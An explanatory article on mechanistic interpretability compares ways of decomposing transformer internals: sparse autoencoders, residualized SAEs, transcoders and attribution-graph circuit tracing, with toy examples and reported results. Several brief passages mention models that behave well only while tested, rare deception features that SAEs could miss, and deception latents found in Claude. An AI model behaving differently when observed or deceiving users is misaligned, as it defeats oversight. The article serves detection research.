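# Choosing what to decompose in a neural network: activations, layer outputs, gradients or weights

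## What can be taken apart inside a neural network

A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are learned from data. Engineers choose the training procedure, but they don't specify what the trained network will compute, and they can't tell by reading its billions of weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out this computation by studying the network's internals. Researchers usually split the network into small parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess by interfering with that part. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives safety as a main reason for this work, because behavioural tests alone can miss a model that behaves well only during training or testing.

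A neural network uses weight matrices, which stay the same across inputs, to compute intermediate vectors, which change with the input. Researchers can decompose the activations that build up over many layers, the output that a single layer adds to them, the gradients that measure how sensitive the network's output is to them, or the weights themselves. These choices yield different parts, and researchers disagree about which parts to trust.

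### Inside a transformer layer

Most of this research deals with transformers, the network design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words; an image model uses small patches) and gives each token a vector, often thousands of numbers long. That vector is the residual state. It passes through the layers in order, and each layer adds two things to it:

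h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn(h) is the attention write. Attention is the only step in which tokens exchange information: it looks at the states of other tokens, weights them by relevance, and adds a mixture of what it finds there. MLP(h′) is the MLP write. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles each token separately, and in its classic form it computes

MLP(h′) = W₂ ReLU(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

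where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. One row of W₁, the ReLU behind it and the matching column of W₂ make up a neuron. The row reads one direction of the state, the ReLU decides whether the neuron responds, and the column is what the neuron writes if it does.

Real transformers also rescale the state before passing it to each sublayer. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) includes this step in its version of these equations. For a fixed input, the rescaling is close to multiplying by a constant, so many analyses leave it out of the notation.

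Each layer adds to the state without overwriting it, so the state after any number of layers is the starting vector plus every write so far. Each write stays in the sum unless a later write cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the state into one score for each possible next token.

This gives five objects to decompose. The residual state, the attention write and the MLP write are vectors that the network computes as it runs. The weight matrices are fixed once training ends. The gradient is defined for a chosen output, such as the score of one word. For each entry of a state, it gives the rate at which that output would change if the entry rose a little. Researchers mostly use gradients to estimate each internal unit's contribution, which is how much the unit raised or lowered the chosen output on one input.

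### The same computation, seen four ways

A network with a two-number state shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the state is h = (3, 1) and attention adds nothing. The MLP has one neuron, which takes the first coordinate, computes ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, and adds (0, 2) to the state, making it (3, 3). The output is the second coordinate, 3.

| Object | What it shows here | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
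| Residual state after the layer | (3, 3): two large entries | which entry the output uses, and which layer supplied it |
| MLP write | (0, 2) | what triggered the write, and whether anything later reads it |
| Contributions to the output | (0, 3) | the rule that produced the 3 |
| Weights | add to the second coordinate twice the amount by which the first exceeds 2 | whether real inputs ever push the first coordinate past 2 |

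The contributions are the gradient at the new state, (0, 1), multiplied entry by entry with the state. They change with the state at which the gradient is taken. At the old state (3, 1), the gradient is (2, 1), because the neuron is on and doubles any further rise in the first coordinate. Multiplying this gradient by the state gives (6, 1), which sums to 7, although the output is 3. The surplus of 4 comes from the threshold, which the gradient does not reflect while the neuron is on. Setting the first coordinate to zero would lower the output by 2, rather than by its contribution of 6.

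An analyst who has the weights can work out that at (1, 1) the neuron stays off and the output is 1. An analyst who has only the vectors would have to run that input to find out. But if no real input ever took the first coordinate above 2, the rule would be true but useless, and the analyst couldn't tell that from the weights.

### Why neurons are hard to read

Each coordinate in the toy network has one job, but a single neuron in a trained network often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) set out in detail. In this account, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when there are more features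 than neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out one neuron per feature. The network can instead give each feature its own direction, almost at right angles to the others. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many such directions.

Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, readings along nearby directions pick up a little of it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength t, its own direction reads t and the other two read −t/2. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so three features fit into two dimensions without error if only one is present at a time. If two features are present, both with strength t, each reads only t/2. If all three are present at equal strength, their vectors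 add up to zero, which is indistinguishable from having no features present. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. In a simple counterexample from Shi and colleagues, two features start on two separate neurons, and the whole arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the features' directions are still at right angles, so they don't interfere. Barez and colleagues also treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and note that polysemantic neurons can appear even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. This issue hardly applies to the residual state, because no ReLU acts on its coordinates one at a time, so there is no particular reason to expect an individual coordinate to be meaningful.

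### Sparse dictionary learning

If a vector is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to recover the stock from many examples of such vectors. Neuroscientists and signal engineers worked on this problem in the 1990s under the name of sparse coding. The version now in use for language models is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a wide network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild a vector from a few active units. For a vector h it computes

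z = ReLU(Eh + b)  (encoder)

ĥ = Dz + c  (decoder)

Each hidden unit is a latent. Row i of the matrix E is the direction that latent i reads, zᵢ is how strongly it responds, and column dᵢ of the matrix D is the direction it writes into the reconstruction ĥ. There are far more latents than entries in h. Training minimises, on average over a large sample of vectors, the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

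The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, with a strength set by λ, and drives most latents to zero on any one input. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used this form on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise training could reduce it by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, without making the latents any sparser. The penalty also lowers the activity of latents that should be on. Several newer designs avoid this by giving each latent a threshold or by keeping only the k largest responses.

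The ReLU helps the encoder separate features that are rarely present together. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share a single dimension, one increasing its value and the other decreasing it. The best linear readout recovers half the variance of each feature, however rare they are. A ReLU readout fails only when both are present, so it recovers about 99% of the variance if each appears on 1% of inputs.

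An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active at one position. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and L0 was below 300 in each. A dead latent is one that almost never activates and so wastes capacity. They counted a latent as dead if it did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. By this measure, about 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

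Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. For example, a latent for "bank" may divide into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Splitting is not necessarily an improvement, because the training loss can favour it even when the data has no narrower features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial dataset with exactly two true features, on which a dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower combined training loss than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalties on activity.

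An SAE can decompose a layer's output just as well as the residual state. Related methods go further: a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, and parameter decomposition splits the weight matrices into simple pieces.

### Three tests for a decomposition

Any decomposition produces parts, but whether they are useful depends on what one wants from them. The arguments over what to decompose are about three requirements for the parts.

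One requirement is that the parts match the computation the model performs, a property known as mechanistic faithfulness. Suppose an analyst explains the toy network with a neuron that has no threshold, and simply multiplies the first coordinate by two thirds and adds the result to the second. At (3, 1) this neuron writes (0, 2), as the real one does, so every later number agrees. But at (1, 1) it adds 2/3, while the real neuron adds nothing. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, and reserve the top level for explanations that correctly predict how both the model's internals and its behaviour respond to changes the explanation was not fitted to. The analyst's explanation would not reach that level, because it fails when the input changes to (1, 1).

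People also want to change behaviour predictably by changing the parts, and they use two operations for this. Ablation removes a part, or sets it to a neutral value, to see what changes. In the toy example, setting the first coordinate to zero takes the output from 3 to 1. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding (2, 0) to the toy state gives (5, 1), the neuron writes (0, 6), and the output rises to 7. With an SAE, the added vector is usually one latent's decoder direction times a chosen strength. Dimakopoulos and colleagues also scale it by the average length of the state, so that strengths are roughly comparable across models. Barez and colleagues count a part as the unit behind a behaviour only if removing it removes the behaviour, activating it alone produces the behaviour, and unrelated behaviour stays the same.

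The remaining test is whether the parts help someone find or stop a safety problem, such as deception or a hidden aim, and do so better than methods that take less effort. Finding a latent with an alarming label does not show that they do. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world are different things.

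### Why a low reconstruction error is not enough

SAE training does not optimise for any of these tests. According to *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of SAE benchmarks, the field has mostly worked on the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. The evidence suggests that an SAE can reconstruct its vectors well without having found the right parts.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial vectors out of 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Explained variance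 therefore did not distinguish the SAE that found the most true directions from the others, though it might at a stricter target than 71%. People accept scores in this range in practice, and Templeton and colleagues report at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet. On real activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, SAEs could get most of the score without learning the parts: those with directions or firing patterns held at or near random values explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for fully trained ones.

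A reconstruction with low squared error can still fail to preserve the model's behaviour, because squared error weights a direction by how much it varies, and the model may hardly use that direction. If the final toy state were (30, 3), a reconstruction of (30, 0) would keep 99% of the squared length and lose the whole output. Shi and colleagues cite an example from a real model, in which an SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, although scrambling that direction barely changed the model's output anywhere after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the output as well as later activations used two. They also cite an experiment in which researchers split a concept's vector into a small component, chosen for its effect on the output, and a remainder. The small component held 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's component brought that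 concept into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped.

It is hard to find a better score than reconstruction error. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so every quality score for an SAE is a proxy, as Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. He audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench and found two whose scores, at some settings, got worse the longer the SAE trained. Another option is to measure how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, but this has a similar weakness. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that some SAEs score about the same as others on this measure but clearly lower on several other measures.

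For safety, the main problem is that SAEs can miss rare features. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, the SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent directions. A feature that appears on one input in a million adds almost nothing to the average error, so giving it a latent barely reduces that error. If a model deceives its users only in unusual circumstances, the feature behind the deception could be one of these rare features.

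## The case for decomposing residual states

Many of the largest SAE projects decompose the residual state, mainly because later layers have no other record of the earlier computation. Anything the model computes about a token that later layers use at that position must therefore be in the state. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) calls the residual stream, the series of these states from layer to layer, the "main thoroughfare" for information.

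Templeton and colleagues had two further reasons for using the residual state of Claude 3 Sonnet. The state has fewer entries than the MLP has neurons, so training an SAE on it takes less compute. Using the state should also reduce the problem of cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each contribute a small part of one feature. An SAE trained on one layer's contribution would capture only part of the feature, but the state contains the sum of the contributions. They picked the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there.

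People can also use one SAE for several jobs. A latent's response shows whether its feature is present, and a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on such responses, can look for a broader property. To steer the model, people add the latent's decoder direction to the state. The right directions for reading and steering are only roughly the same, though advocates of decomposing residual states often say that the same directions serve for both. If feature A has direction (1, 0) and feature B has direction (0.6, 0.8), then (1, 0) is the right vector to add for A. But reading along (1, 0) also picks up 0.6 of any B that is present, while reading along (1, −0.75) picks up A and none of B. An SAE can handle this because each latent has separate reading and writing directions. The best SAE may still depend on the job. The interpretability company Goodfire found that narrower and sparser SAEs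 steer better, and expects them to classify worse.

### From Claude 3 Sonnet to current models

Before 2024, researchers had mostly tried SAEs on small language models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they fixed the latent at ten times its maximum response, the model described itself as the bridge.

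Templeton and colleagues' tests of a latent for errors in code are more informative. The latent responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to misspellings in English prose. Forcing it on made the model report an error in correct code. Forcing it to a large negative value made the model predict what faulty code would have printed without the fault. They picked examples that were easy to interpret, so these examples are weak evidence about the average latent. They also compared random latents with random neurons, and the latents were clearly easier to interpret on an automated test. For 82% of the latents they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so inspecting neurons would not have found the same features.

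SAEs now exist for much larger models. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team trained SAEs on every layer of seven of its models, and almost all of the SAEs had a negligible number of dead latents. The team used them to classify toxic text, compare benchmarks, steer models and improve model training. When one model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, the team found a strongly active latent for Chinese text and removed the Chinese by suppressing that latent.

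Often one layer is enough. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses one SAE, trained at one layer, for each of six models. Anthropic used SAE latents in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE about two thirds of the way through that model. Suresh and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on children's stories without typos. When they put a typo in every word, the text activated nearly 30% more distinct latents, so counting active latents, without interpreting each one, may help detect unfamiliar inputs.

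The main practical complaint is the amount of output. In June 2026, Anthropic noted that even a short transcript produces thousands to millions of latent responses, many of them about syntax or word choice. Its researchers have tried averaging the state over a whole turn of conversation before applying the SAE. Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) still used the residual state but replaced the SAE with two language models, training one to describe the state in words and the other to rebuild it from the description.

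### Duplicates across layers

A residual state mixes what the latest layer computed with what earlier layers passed on. If layer 3 writes a direction and nothing cancels it, SAEs at layers 4, 5 and 20 may all learn a latent for it. Finding that latent at layer 20 then doesn't show that layer 20 did anything. Duplicates also make it hard to edit several layers at once, because a direction added at each of ten layers may accumulate to ten times the intended strength.

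One way to measure the overlap is to apply an SAE to layers it was not trained on, as *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) does with GPT-2 small. An SAE from layer 8 left 14% of the variance unexplained at its own layer, 30% at layer 7 and 25% at layer 9, so adjacent layers have much in common. The overlap fades quickly, though. The same SAE left 77% unexplained at layer 4 and 138% at layer 10, which is worse than always guessing the average state. The duplicates also seem to be concentrated among the more reliable latents. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), latents in GPT-2 that reappear when training starts from different random values are much more likely than others to have a close match in the next layer's SAE.

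Defenders can reply that duplicates don't matter to someone who works at a single layer. For example, a monitor can check a state for signs of deception without identifying which layer added them. Duplicates are still a problem for anyone who wants to trace a computation or edit several layers together.

For those uses, one option is a single SAE for all layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one by treating the state at each layer as a separate example. A direction that persists across layers then needs only one latent, which they expected to switch on at some layer and stay on. Most latents were active at several layers over a large sample of tokens, but usually at only one layer on any single token. The variance in a latent's active layer was only about 1 to 10% as large within a single token as across all tokens. Lawson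 and colleagues attribute this to representation drift, meaning that the model changes how it encodes information from layer to layer. A shared dictionary therefore removes duplicate latents but doesn't make it easy to follow a feature through the network.

Crosscoders reconstruct several layers jointly from one set of latents. Barez and colleagues describe them as another way to handle features spread across layers. Lawson and colleagues considered a similar design but rejected it because each latent would have a single activation for all layers, so researchers couldn't see how it changed from layer to layer.

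### Residualized SAEs

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, keep a separate SAE for each layer, but train it only on what an earlier layer fails to predict. "Residualized" refers to the remainder of this prediction, which is different from the residual state. For two chosen layers with states h₁ and h₂, the method works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary SAE on h₁, which gives a reconstruction ĥ₁.
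2. Fit an affine map, which is a matrix A plus a constant vector c, so that Ah₁ + c predicts h₂ as closely as possible. Poduval and colleagues used 500,000 tokens for this.
3. Compute the remainder r = h₂ − (Ah₁ + c), rescale it to a standard size, and train the second SAE on it.
4. Map the result back to the original space with ĥ₂ = Aĥ₁ + c + r̂, where r̂ is the second SAE's reconstruction of r with the rescaling undone.

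With more layers, steps 2 to 4 repeat for each consecutive pair. The matrix A can account for drift, as long as the drift is the same linear change on every input.

The remainder differs from what the layers in between wrote. Suppose the first coordinate of the earlier toy network takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and the second is always 1. The MLP writes 0, 0, 0, 2 and 4 to the second coordinate. The best affine prediction of this write is the first coordinate minus 0.8, which leaves remainders of 0.8, −0.2, −1.2, −0.2 and 0.8. The affine map predicts part of the neuron's output, and the remainder isn't zero even where the neuron is off. A ReSAE latent therefore describes a deviation from an affine prediction, which need not correspond to anything one layer did.

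Poduval and colleagues compared ReSAEs with ordinary SAEs of the same size, 65,536 latents per layer. On Pythia-1.4B they used four layers and varied k, the number of active latents per SAE, from 40 to 320. On Gemma-2-9B they fixed k at 160 and varied the gap between the chosen layers. Sparse probing tests how well a classifier can identify a label, such as the topic of a news article, from a few latents, or from just one in top-1 probing.

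| Test | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B: variance of the original state explained | 0.823–0.902 | 0.780–0.864 |
| Pythia-1.4B: top-5 probing accuracy, k = 40 | 0.849 | 0.879 |
| Gemma-2-9B: top-1 probing accuracy, gap of 4 layers | 0.786 | 0.840 |
| Gemma-2-9B: top-5 probing accuracy, gap of 4 layers | 0.865 | 0.901 |
| Gemma-2-9B: rise in prediction loss when SAEs replace all chosen layers in one run | 1.591–2.371 | 0.743–1.093 |

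ReSAEs explain less variance but do better at probing, and on Pythia both results come from the same dictionaries. The lower variance follows partly from the way the method reconstructs a state. Subtracting the true h₂ from the formula in step 4 gives

ĥ₂ − h₂ = A(ĥ₁ − h₁) + (r̂ − r)

so a ReSAE inherits the error of the earlier layer and adds its own. The remainder is also harder to reconstruct than the full state, because the map has already taken out the predictable part. An ordinary SAE can score well by reconstructing that part again at every layer.

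This repetition adds little to probing scores, which depend only on whether some latent matches the label. A ReSAE doesn't need latents for what the map predicts, so it can use more of them for information that is new at its layer. Consistent with this, the decoder directions of ReSAEs were less alike in both models. The explanation is plausible, but Poduval and colleagues didn't check whether the latents behind the better probing scores carry new information.

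Ordinary SAEs did better than ReSAEs in some tests. When SAEs replaced all four Pythia layers in one run, ordinary SAEs preserved the model's predictions better at the lowest values of k, and ReSAEs overtook them only at k = 160 and 320. Ordinary SAEs also did better in all eight comparisons in a Pythia test of removing a misleading attribute without damaging useful information. ReSAEs probably have an advantage in the replacement tests, because their reconstruction of a later layer also uses the latents of the earlier layers, even though k is the same for both methods.

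### Features of the data or of the model

Even with duplicates removed, an SAE may describe the data passing through the model and miss what the model does with it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, first gives the example of a model with two inputs, x and y, that happen to lie on a complicated curve. The model treats x and y as unrelated. An SAE could still find latents for segments of the curve, because the curve is in the activations even though the model never uses it.

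Sparsity can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn red, blue, square and circle, with two active at a time. It could also learn one latent for each combination, with only one active at a time, which gives a lower training loss. The states at that layer don't show which set the later layers use.

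There is some evidence that SAEs pick up structure that the model's training did not create. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with randomized weights. In many settings these SAEs scored about as well on interpretability and reconstruction as SAEs for the trained models. But the latents for trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers, while those for random models mostly kept responding to one word or a few. So SAEs find some of what a model has learned, but the usual scores don't measure how much. Probing has the same weakness. The partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.69 on it, against 0.72 for fully trained ones, which is a reason to interpret the ReSAE gains cautiously.

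In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend SAEs against the charge that their latents merely reflect the dataset. They prove that if a model's vectors are sparse sums of fixed features, then under certain conditions an SAE that is too small recovers the most common features first. Changing the data would then change which features an SAE finds, but the features themselves would be real. As the theory predicts, about 70% of the latents in SAEs with 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,000 latents. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26 to 59% of latents matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method for finding directions of high variance.

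These results make it less likely that the latents are accidents of one dataset. They don't show that a model uses the latents, because different datasets share regularities of language, and the results of Heap and colleagues suggest that such regularities can survive even in an untrained network. Another limitation is that Peng and colleagues tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, rather than the states between a chatbot's layers.

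Steering gives more direct evidence that the model uses a latent's direction. If forcing the code-error latent on makes Claude report errors, later layers must respond to that direction. But setting a latent to several times its normal maximum puts the model in an unusual state, so its response may not show how it handles ordinary inputs. Some commenters on the Apollo essay defended SAEs on other grounds. One argued that a dictionary people can read is valuable even if the model divides the same information differently. Another pointed out that nobody can judge whether a classifier that separates A from B is safe without knowing what A and B are, which the weights alone don't show.

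A more technical reply is to change the SAE's training objective. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 small to preserve the model's output instead of the state. An ordinary SAE needed about 69 active latents per token, while theirs needed about 28 for the same loss of prediction quality. However, later states differed considerably from the originals, so the model may have been computing its output differently. When Braun and colleagues also trained the SAE to preserve the later states, it needed about 37 latents and largely avoided this problem. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE. The Apollo essay mentions end-to-end SAEs as a step in the right direction. But one of its authors argues in the comments that anyone who needs information about later computation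 to find the right features has already conceded that the states alone are not enough.

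## The case for decomposing what MLP layers compute

End-to-end SAEs use a model's later computation to choose better latents, but they still decompose the activations at one point in the model. Researchers can also decompose a step of the computation. They have mostly tried this on MLPs, which are convenient because they process each token separately.

There are two ways to decompose what an MLP layer computes, and people often confuse them. One is to train an SAE on the layer's outputs. The other is to train a transcoder, which predicts each output from the layer's input. The neuron in the toy network adds (0, 2) for every unit by which the first coordinate exceeds 2. An SAE trained on its outputs would learn a latent for the direction (0, 1), and it would learn the same latent if the neuron had a different threshold or read a different coordinate. A transcoder can predict the outputs only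 if its latent reads the first coordinate and has a threshold of 2, so it also describes how the neuron computes them.

Other researchers had suggested the idea before, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to explore it in detail. For a vector x that enters the MLP, their transcoder computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

ŷ = Dz + c

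and training minimises, on average over many inputs,

L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

These are the equations of an SAE, except that the target is MLP(x) instead of x. They are also the equations of a classic MLP, with E in place of W₁ and D in place of W₂. A transcoder is therefore a substitute MLP with many more neurons, few of which are active at once, so one can also think of it as a form of parameter decomposition.

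The new target did not make the latents worse. On GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs trained on the MLP's output did at the same L0. The comparison is slightly biased towards transcoders, because Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for them. They also judged 50 transcoder latents and 50 SAE latents from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents.

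### Tracing circuits with transcoders

The main argument for transcoders is that they make it easier to trace circuits, that is, to work out how latents in early layers activate latents in later layers and so produce the output.

SAEs make this difficult whenever the path runs through an MLP, because the effect of one SAE latent on another depends on which of the MLP's neurons are on, and that changes with the input. In the toy network, a small increase in the first coordinate raises the second by twice as much at (3, 1) and has no effect at (1, 1). Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an SAE latent for Polish surnames that activates some latent on the other side of an MLP. An experiment on one text can reveal this link, but it can't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames always do.

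With transcoders, there is a simple formula for the link. Suppose latent i in one layer has activation zᵢ and write direction dᵢ, and latent j in a later layer has read direction eⱼ. Latent i adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual state, and latent j takes the dot product of the state with eⱼ. The direct contribution of i to j at the same token is therefore

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor depends on the input, but the second depends only on the transcoders' weights, so researchers can compute it without running the model on any text.

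For example, let latent A be a copy of the toy neuron, with write direction (0, 2). Let latent B, in a later layer, have read direction (0.5, 1) and a bias of −4. The weight of the link from A to B is 0 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.

| State before A writes | Activation of A | Contribution of A to B | Input to B's ReLU, with A | Input to B's ReLU, without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
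| (3, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| (5, 1) | 3 | 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

The contribution always equals the difference between the last two columns. It is added to B's total before the ReLU, not to B's activation. At (3, 1), A contributes 2, but removing A lowers B's activation only from 0.5 to 0.

Latents can also affect each other across tokens, through attention. If an attention head at a later token gives an earlier token the weight α and applies the matrix W to what it copies, then latent i at the earlier token contributes zᵢ × α × (Wdᵢ · eⱼ) to latent j at the later one. If α is 0.25 and W leaves vectors unchanged, A contributes 0.5 to B instead of 2. Researchers take both α and the factor that rescales the state before each layer from the model's actual run and hold them fixed.

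Tracing a circuit means starting from an output or a latent of interest, finding the earlier latents that contribute most to it, and repeating the process for each of those. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this method by trying to work out what randomly chosen latents in GPT-2 small respond to, without reading any text that activated them. For one latent, the links led back to a semicolon at the current token and to an opening bracket, a surname and a year before it. They guessed that the latent responded to semicolons inside citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the texts that activated it confirmed this.

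*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used the method to build attribution graphs, which show the links behind one output on one prompt. Transcoders don't reproduce an MLP exactly, so these graphs include each layer's leftover error as a separate node. With the errors included, the contributions to a latent add up to its full input. But error nodes are unexplained, and sometimes they are nearly all there is. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

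In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used a graph to design an experiment. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, the graph contained latents for "accountant", which activated latents that promote "an". Setting such planning latents to zero made the model less likely to produce "an" on prompts it had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely on prompts it had got wrong, while multiplying random latents did not help. They then repeated the experiment with all other latents frozen, so that the planning latents could only affect the output directly. The effects were much weaker, which supports the graph's indirect route through the latents that promote "an". Changing the planning latents made almost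 no difference when the right word was "a", probably because the models favour "a" anyway.

The biggest gap in these graphs comes from holding attention fixed. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally, and a later sentence breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because it attends to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction. It doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part.

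### Transcoder latents or neurons?

An ordinary neuron also has a read direction and a write direction, so one could trace circuits through neurons without training a transcoder. Transcoders are worth the effort only if their latents are easier to understand than neurons, or if fewer of them are needed to trace a circuit.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoder latents with neurons on prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a later year. In one MLP, they kept only the latents or neurons that varied most across the prompts and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, latents preserved more of the behaviour than neurons did. The 24th latent promoted all years equally, and including it made performance drop sharply. Ameisen and colleagues set weakly active neurons to zero and also found that neurons gave worse results than transcoders.

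Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, dispute the size of this advantage. They studied 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and found many latents whose read and write directions nearly match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, such latents accounted for 58 to 83% of all latent activations. They also kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained a linear map to correct the result. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.

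But transcoders did capture some concepts that neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best-matching transcoder latent responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. So transcoders seem most useful for narrow concepts and for early layers, where few of their latents are copies of neurons. In late layers, it makes sense to try the neurons first.

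### Skip and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder with k active latents acts on that input like a matrix of rank k or less, plus a constant. The original MLP usually has many more neurons on, so a few latents may not be able to reproduce even the simple, linear part of what it does. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, dealt with this by adding a linear path around the latents:

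ŷ = Dz + Sx + c

They called this a skip transcoder. Like the affine map in a ReSAE, the matrix S accounts for whatever a linear rule can predict. Tracing still works, because a skip path in a layer between latents i and j adds only a fixed amount, Sdᵢ · eⱼ, to the weight of their link. But S is not sparse, so part of the MLP's computation moves into a matrix that nobody has interpreted.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released skip transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They found the skip path left less of the variance unexplained at the same L0. In a test on one prompt, fewer latents were also needed with the skip path to account for a given share of the influence on the output.

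Cross-layer transcoders address repetition between layers. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for the country that goes with Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven latents in successive layers, all of them for Copenhagen. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the state at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one latent can replace the whole chain. The reconstruction at layer l is

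ŷˡ = Σₘ≤ₗ Dᵐ→ˡ zᵐ

where zᵐ holds the activations of the latents that read at layer m, and Dᵐ→ˡ holds their write directions for layer l. All layers train together, on the sum of their squared errors plus a sparsity penalty. The weight of a link is now a sum over the layers in between. If a latent writes (0, 2) at layer 3 and (0, 1) at layer 4, its link to latent B at layer 5 has a weight of 2 + 1 = 3.

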